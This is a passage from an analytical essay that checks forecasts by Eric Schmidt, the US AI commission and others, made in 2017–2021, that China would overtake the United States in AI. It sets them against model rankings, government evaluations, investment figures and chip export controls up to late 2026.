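In June 2021, three months after the final report, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*. Reason's *Amazing New Chinese A.I.-Powered Language Model Wu Dao 2.0 Unveiled* reported that it could work with pictures and text, in both Chinese and English. Anyone worried about the commission's forecast could reasonably have taken the announcement as confirmation.

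In a talk summarized in Scale AI's *Eric Schmidt Discusses the Geopolitics of AI*, Schmidt recalled that in March "we believed we were ahead", and said that by June China had demonstrated a model comparable to GPT-3. The summary's own conclusion is that China had proved the Americans wrong. It doesn't name the model, but the dates fit Wu Dao 2.0.

Wu Dao 2.0 appeared about a year after GPT-3. If it was only as good, China was about a year behind, which fits the estimate that, according to Klein, Schmidt had given the Senate in February. Wu Dao 2.0 confirmed his estimate, but he seems to have taken it as bad news because he had not expected confirmation so soon.

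The tenfold difference in parameters is, by itself, weak evidence of which model was better. Some designs use only a small fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and a large model trained on too little text will do worse than a smaller one trained on enough. Independent tests could have settled the question, but the Chinese models of the time were hard to compare with American ones. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs*, a study of 26 large Chinese models, found that developers had trained many of them only on Chinese data and tested them only on Chinese-language benchmarks.

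As in China, organizations in Russia, France and South Korea were following OpenAI by training similar models, some of them much smaller. Jack Clark, whom VentureBeat described as OpenAI's policy director, called the trend "model diffusion". This fits Schmidt's view that others copy a published method quickly. But copying one method doesn't give a country the next one, and Wu Dao 2.0 "failed to make a splash", according to *The Sino-American tech race*, an article that circulated in an unsigned copy. The GlobalData analyst who supported Chaillan in 2021 had expected projects like Wu Dao 2.0 to secure China's position.

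### What language models needed

The way engineers train a language model explains why the usual indicators did not reflect the change. They start with a huge collection of text. Software gives the model a passage with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct words.

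China's supposed advantage in data was of little use for building ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words, largely from public web pages. It paid people to write and rate answers when turning a later model into ChatGPT, but needed far fewer of those examples. Payment records and street-camera footage contain almost none of the written explanation, argument and computer code that language models learn from. *The Sino-American tech race* suggests that Wu Dao 2.0 disappointed because its makers lacked data, even though China had been called the Saudi Arabia of data. The commission's loop of users, data and algorithms also failed to predict OpenAI's success, since the company had no search engine, shop or social network before ChatGPT.

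Adjusting billions of parameters that many times takes a great deal of compute. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for about 100 days. At $10,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $250 million. A laboratory with 1,000 of these chips would have needed almost seven years to do the same training. So the number of laboratories in a country matters much less than whether any of them can assemble that many chips in one place, which counts of 5G masts or surveillance cameras don't show.

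The commissioners understood that computing costs were rising. Their draft worried that universities and small companies could no longer afford the most advanced research, and it proposed a public computing service to help them. They treated the cost as a problem of fairness within the United States, but it also gave the country an advantage over China, because the companies that could pay were mostly American and the leading chip designer was too. According to *The Sino-American tech race*, more than half of the 26 Chinese models in GovAI's study depended on Nvidia for processing power. The October 2022 export controls then restricted that supply.

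Most of the money came from private investors, and government plans are a poor guide to those. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) compared the two countries using the company database Crunchbase:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 9,500 | 1,944 |
| Investments received | 59,534 | 8,194 |
| Estimated total value | $605 billion | $86 billion |

The American total is about seven times the Chinese one. Crunchbase may well miss more Chinese deals than American ones, and ITIF warned that definitions of an AI company vary, but such errors would have to be huge to close the gap. The average investment was about $10 million in both countries, so the American total was larger because there were many more investments, a few of them enormous. By January 2023 Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI and was discussing another $10 billion, according to Gordon's newsletter.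 That $10 billion was about ten times what the US government had spent on all civilian AI research in fiscal 2020.

Along with this investment, the United States had a large lead in the number of models. In 2023 it produced 61 notable AI models and China produced 15, according to ITIF (2024). For foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses, the totals were 109 for the United States and 20 for China.

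Skilled teams are harder to count. A few hundred people in a handful of companies knew how to run training on this scale, but national totals of researchers or papers don't distinguish them from tens of thousands of others. A count of papers gives the GPT-3 paper the same weight as a Chinese paper on a minor improvement in license-plate recognition. Citation counts correct for this only slowly, and they miss training methods that a company neither publishes nor patents. So the forecast about highly cited papers could be accurate without giving any warning of ChatGPT. CSET's breakdown by topic was more useful because it showed that the United States was strong in transformers and China in computer vision.

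Censorship was another disadvantage that the comparisons mostly left out. In July 2023 China's internet regulator required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", although it softened other parts of an earlier proposal. Ensuring that a chatbot never produces a forbidden sentence is much harder than removing a forbidden page from a search engine. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Comparative Analysis* attributed America's lead to its more permissive approach to speech and its industry's edge in the underlying technology.

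### Where the officials were right

Robert Work's assessment held up best. ChatGPT depended on the three layers where he had put the United States ahead: talent, hardware and algorithms. He gave those layers extra weight, which looked arbitrary at the time but was correct for language models. He was wrong mainly about data. His success also shows that the officials had the right information. They listed the American strengths correctly but based their view of the trend on other things.

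The commission was less accurate about who would make the advance. In the draft, the commissioners warned that a country relying too heavily on private firms to drive innovation "will not win this strategic competition". OpenAI and its investors then made, with little help from the federal government, the kind of uncertain investment that the commissioners had expected companies to avoid. The commissioners could reply that companies had built on decades of public funding, and the draft cites a study that traced 82 percent of algorithms in use to universities and federally funded nonprofits. That is a good argument for funding universities, but weaker evidence that the United States was about to lose because it funded them too little.

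Events after ChatGPT's release partly support the warnings about military adoption, and the release itself does not disprove them. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI in August 2023, more than eight months after ChatGPT came out, and launched GenAI.mil more than two years after that. The US armed forces were slow to get a technology that Americans had invented, which is what Chaillan and the commission had complained about.

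### What Schmidt and Work said next

Schmidt had begun to emphasize American strengths before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2022, in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (Schmidt 2022), he returned to the Tortoise index that he had used two years earlier to forecast that China would overtake the United States. This time he pointed to the American lead in talent, where the United States scored five times as high as China, and to its leads in research and commercial AI. He gave no date in that passage for China to overtake. He was still alarmed about "platform dominance", and told Northrop in June that the battle for it between China and the West would define the rest of our lives.

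Platforms were also the main subject when Schmidt and Work spoke to reporters on 12 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT was released. According to the transcript, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), Schmidt's examples were TikTok and Huawei, which he said had got so far ahead in 5G that the United States had to ban its equipment. Work said losing would mean China controlling the world's digital infrastructure and the production of critical technology. The chief executive of their new organization said the country must not be "5G'd again".

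Schmidt called what large language models could do incredible, but he mentioned them only when answering a question about whether people might lose control of AI. His point was that humans had chosen the models' objectives. Neither he nor Work used them as an example of the competition with China. Both men were still preparing for a repeat of the last contest, weeks before an American company released ChatGPT, the next important platform.

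Work was more positive about military adoption that day than the commission had been. Without giving figures, he said that AI had predicted attacks in Afghanistan about a week ahead with great accuracy, and that everyone in the Pentagon was now using it to predict when parts would fail.

After ChatGPT's release, Schmidt argued that the United States had a lead to protect. In April 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). If the lead was two years and China kept working, the pause would have cut it by a quarter. That September, he and his coauthor wrote in the preface to SCSP's report that language models were a "step change" and a fundamentally different path for AI. They wanted the United States to maintain "a commanding lead",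 but did not ask whether this different path changed the commission's forecast.

In May 2024 Schmidt told a conference in Washington that the United States was ahead of China by "two or three years, probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He thought that a shortage of chips was China's biggest obstacle. As he often did, he attached a condition: "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up." In February 2021 he had put the lead at one or two years, so by his own estimates it had grown by about a year in a little over three years. His 2020 forecast had implied that the lead would disappear by 2030 at the latest. The magazine does not report him comparing these estimates.

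The larger number was soon outdated as a description of the models. In 2025 Recorded Future put Chinese generative models only three to six months behind American ones. Schmidt also shifted his warnings from who had the best model to whose models people would use. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he predicted that most of the world would choose China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, over America's closed ones, according to a repost titled *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*. The reason is mostly price and control, since a government or company with little money can run an open-weight model on its own machines. His prediction could come true even if the best models stayed American.

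By March 2026, Schmidt was saying that China was winning in robotics, according to *Eric Schmidt on China AI*, an unsigned summary of his views. He contrasted China's focus on applying AI with the American preference for "crazy" bets on human-level AI. This claim is much narrower than his January 2020 forecast, which was about AI in general. He may be right about robots, since China's factories give it an obvious advantage there. But a lead in robots would not by itself make the 2020 forecast correct, and he would have to say which kind of lead he had meant.

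## How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Schmidt's January 2020 forecast that China would overtake the United States has three years left, and most of the other forecasts have longer. It is too early to judge them fully, but the dates for some parts have already passed.

### The dated forecasts

| Speaker and date | What they expected | Condition | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, November 2017 | The American lead would last five years, then China would catch up very fast | None | From late 2022 |
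| The commission, November 2019 | The United States could lose its status as the primary base for AI | "Without a reversal of current trends" | To 2029 |
| Schmidt, January 2020 | China would overtake the United States | "Unless trends change" | 2025–2030 |
| The commission, March 2021 | China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader | "If current trends do not change" | To 2031 |
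| The commission, March 2021 | The US armed forces could lose their technical advantage | If they did not adopt AI faster | To 2031 |
| Work, March 2021 | China would pull ahead technologically | If the Pentagon did not take the steps he recommended | To 2031 |
| Work, April 2021 | China could catch up in algorithms | None | 2026–2031 |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | China already led in AI | None | 2021 |
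| Chaillan, October 2021 | The United States would have no chance against China | Unless it woke up "NOW" | 2036–2041 |

Chaillan's claim about where China stood in October 2021 is the easiest to judge, and it was wrong for general-purpose models. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Its comparison doesn't cover 2021, but ChatGPT's release shortly before 2023 caught China's largest technology companies unprepared, which suggests they weren't ahead in 2021 either.

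Schmidt's guess from 2017 has held up better than his forecast from 2020. In November 2022, five years after his guess, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the United States was clearly ahead. China then closed most of the gap in a little over two years, as became obvious in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Schmidt was right about the timing but only partly right about the result, because China has not drawn level on most measures.

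Nearly two years of the five-year range he gave in 2020 have passed without China overtaking the United States in general-purpose models. His forecast could still come true in the rest of that range.

Several of the other forecasts will be hard to judge even after their deadlines pass, because the speakers said "could". If China is still behind in 2031, the commissioners can say that they described a possibility. Work's forecast has the same problem, but it is narrower because it covers only one layer of AI, algorithms, and the period it covers began in April 2026.

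### How many months behind

The strongest public models in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best Chinese models trail them by several months. Researchers measure this lag by finding how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On this index, Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The comparison only covers models up to December 2025. At that point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model listed, scored 145.3. Epoch AI separately found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress.

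The nearest figure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and eight points since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates China's position, though it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models. The two averages imply that the top score was rising by about two points a month, up from just over one. If so, the lag in months shrank mainly because both groups were improving faster, and the gap in ability stayed about the same.

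The US government's estimate of the gap is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Its analysts estimated each question's difficulty from which models solved it, and each model's ability from which questions it solved. They weighted five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

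DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (United States) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics competition | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| Translating software between programming languages, not public | 78% | 44% |
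| Hard cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models scored similarly on well-known public tests, but their scores differed widely on tests that developers could not have seen. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model's score overstate its ability. The public mathematics tests were also nearly too easy for both models, so their scores on those tests could not differ much.

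CAISI works for a government that might want the gap to look wide. But its analysts committed to their list of tests before seeing the results, and they reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions to check that they were running the model properly. The gap is probably closer to eight months than to two. Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, though, because they are withheld to keep them out of training data.

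China's best model since then is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the startup Moonshot released in October 2026. It scored 55 on an index of ten tests, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It ranked fourth at its launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (VentureBeat, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That gap is about the same size as Moonshot's gain over its previous model, which was released in July and scored 44.

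The new model's performance also varies by task. It did very well on tasks that require writing code, running it and fixing errors, but by Moonshot's own figures it scored 30 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. Franzen concluded that buyers should choose a model for each kind of work rather than rely on overall rank.

All these estimates cover only models available outside the companies that made them. If American companies hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese companies do, China is further behind than estimated.

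### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

A much smaller number got more attention in 2026. In its yearly AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and stood at 2.7 percent in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's operators turn the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top American rating, 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had the top Chinese one, 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

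That percentage has no fixed meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Predictions about who would win depend only on the differences between ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing them. The ratings would then be 503 and 464, and the same 39 points would be a gap of 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the gap would be 1.6 percent.

The difference itself does mean something. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the higher-rated model should win a share of comparisons equal to

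1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is its lead in points.

| Date | American lead in points | Share of comparisons the American model should win |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 300 | 85% |
| February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

China had improved greatly since the first months after ChatGPT's release. But the US lead also grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 a year later. Stanford's analysts fairly described the gap as fluctuating, though "effectively closed" is a generous summary of it.

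In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between US and Chinese AI at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". If that is the Arena gap, it can't be the lowest, since Stanford's figure for February 2025 was 0.4 percent.

A 56 percent win rate and an eight-month lead can both describe the same two models, because models improve so quickly that a lag of several months makes only a modest difference in votes. The top American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, which is 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals a little over five months of progress.

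The difference shrinks further on easy requests. If a user asks for a polite email, both models will write a good one, and the vote may come down to tone or length. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high. If a task is easy enough for GPT-5.5 to solve 99 percent of the time, DeepSeek's model should still solve it about 89 percent of the time, and few users would notice the difference. Its expected success rate drops to about 42 percent on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time.

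There are also doubts about Arena's ratings. Stanford HAI cited a 2025 analysis that found companies could raise their ratings by training on Arena-style data, and that some might test several versions of a model and publish only the best. Either practice would make the ratings partly a measure of how well a company had adapted to Arena. Nobody has shown that either practice favors one country over the other.

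### Where each country leads

China still leads in the number of papers and patents, and the forecast about highly cited papers that Schmidt relied on looks broadly right so far. China also leads in industrial robots, according to Caixin Global's (2026) digest of the AI Index. That supports Schmidt's recent claim about robotics, although a factory robot that repeats one movement may contain very little AI.

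The United States leads in money and compute. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Caixin, about nine times the yearly sum that the commission wanted Congress to reach in 2026. The country also has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other, according to Stanford HAI. The chips inside them are better evidence than the number of buildings, which is a crude measure for the same reason that the number of supercomputers was in 2019. Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, while Huawei, its main Chinese rival, has a small but growing share.

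The United States' lead in talent looks less secure than its other leads in AI. It still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Robert Work had warned of this risk.

His forecast about algorithms may already be coming true. When Chinese companies get close to American results with much less compute, one explanation is that their methods are as good or better. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 145.3 after training that took an estimated 4.8 septillion calculations. xAI's Grok 4, released the same month, scored 147.4 after roughly 100 times as many. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI may have been unusually inefficient. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with far less compute than Grok 4, though still about 14 times as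 much as Alibaba's model.

The other explanation is that Chinese companies learned from American models. In distillation, engineers train a model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts told the magazine that this was not the only reason for the progress. Whether Work was right depends on how much of China's efficiency is its own, which outsiders can't yet determine.

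China's most visible success in adoption is with open-weight models, which American companies have started to build on because they are cheap and easy to customize. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of all text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). That figure probably overstates the Chinese share of business use, since OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while large customers often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

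Gul also argues that the two industries are structured differently. Three American companies compete for first place, while dozens of Chinese companies produce good models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. China might therefore never have a single company that beats the Americans at everything, but it could still lead in one field after another. ByteDance has come close to leading in video generation. Neither Schmidt nor the commission said whether leading in separate fields would count as overtaking the United States.

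### The military balance

The public knows much less about military AI than about chatbots. No outside tester can rank American and Chinese targeting software or drone swarms. The most detailed public study of what Chinese forces buy covers contracts from 2020, when the two countries' spending looked roughly equal.

Cyberattack ability is a partial exception, because testers can measure it on public models and both militaries care about it. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study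 shows*, 2026).

That gap was bigger than Arena suggested, but it may not have lasted. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent on Artificial Analysis' cyber index, up from its predecessor's 41. The American models had also improved, and none of these results shows what either country's cyber units can do with private models and their own tools.

Outsiders can only partly check the commission's military forecast. They can see from GenAI.mil that the armed forces have started to adopt AI faster, but they can't tell whether the American advantage has survived.

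### What chip controls have done to Chinese laboratories

American policy changed the trends most in compute, through the export controls of October 2022 and later additions to them. The simplest evidence counts against the controls' effectiveness, since China closed nearly the whole Arena gap between May 2023 and February 2025, while they were in force.

This does not show that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up sooner or gone ahead. The controls also had large gaps. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, where the rules on selling chips to China did not apply, and some obtained smuggled chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict such rentals by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

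Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A laboratory's best model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. A 12-month interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, provided that each new model was as good as it would otherwise have been. China's national lag would grow by less because other companies release models in between, although the same rule affects them too.

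The reported delays are harder to interpret. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has delayed its GLM-5.5 model. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes this to both the rule and new technical barriers that OpenAI and Anthropic have built against distillation. But the rule was one week old when that story appeared, and training a large model takes months. The barriers must therefore explain much of the delay so far, unless data centers had already begun turning away Chinese customers.

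Some press coverage was bleak. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described an attack on tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months behind competitors. If that is the total lag, it is only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI had measured in the spring, though much longer than the four months Epoch found for open-weight models.

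China's best answer to the chip controls would be to train models on its own chips. Gul reported that Meituan did this with LongCat 2.0, which was released in June 2026 and used no Nvidia hardware. By the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Its popularity doesn't prove that it is near the frontier, and one success doesn't show that Chinese factories can make enough chips for everyone. But it is a clear advance on 2020, when, according to Imbrie and colleagues, Chinese chips had succeeded mainly at running finished models. The controls may have hastened this advance by giving Chinese developers a reason to buy Chinese chips.

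China's dependence on American chips and models also affects the forecasts. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay of 1 December 2026, the pseudonymous tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divided China's capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, to work out how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The distinction matters just as much for whether China can overtake the United States. A company that learns from another's models can follow closely behind, but to get ahead it needs something else, because there is no better model left to learn from. The seven- or eight-month lag may therefore make China look closer to overtaking than it is.

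### Wrong, early or self-defeating

After Schmidt and the commission made their conditional forecasts, the US government restricted chip exports to China and subsidized domestic chip factories, and investors put large sums into American AI. A proper test of the forecasts would require knowing where China would stand if none of this had happened.

The warnings could have prevented what they predicted only if they led to policies that held China back. They plausibly led to the chip controls, given the commission's influence on those controls. The policies have plausibly held China back since about 2023, and Moonshot's expectations are good evidence that compute now limits at least one leading laboratory.

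But neither link explains why the United States was ahead in the first place. OpenAI released ChatGPT too soon after the first controls for them to have made the difference. The largest change was in private investment, and investors were responding to ChatGPT and the prospect of profit. Congress never provided most of the research money the commission said was necessary. So the trends did change, but mostly not because anyone heeded the warnings.

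Whether the forecasts were wrong also depends on which trends the forecasters meant. Schmidt listed his in 2020, and several continued. China kept its lead in 5G, and its highly cited research grew about as fast as he expected. If those were the trends that mattered, his condition that trends not change was mostly met, and China should by now be close to overtaking the US in AI generally. It is close in research papers but still months behind in the best models. This is the strongest reason to call his forecast wrong, at least in its reasoning. He could reply that "unless trends change" referred to trends in general, but a condition that broad would excuse almost any failed forecast.

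The argument that the warnings were early depends on the size of China's lag. Schmidt put it at one or two years in February 2021, and CAISI put it at about eight months in the spring of 2026. If the lag fell from 18 months to eight in just over five years and keeps falling at that rate, it would reach zero around the middle of 2030. That would be slightly late for Schmidt's forecast and in time for the commission's.

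Such a calculation is unreliable because it combines one man's estimate with a government test and ignores his own May 2024 estimate of two or three years. Epoch's measurements, which use one method throughout, don't show the lag shrinking steadily toward zero. It has moved between four and 14 months since 2023. Every frontier model in that time has come from the United States, though China has shown that it can follow quickly, as Schmidt told the Senate in 2021.
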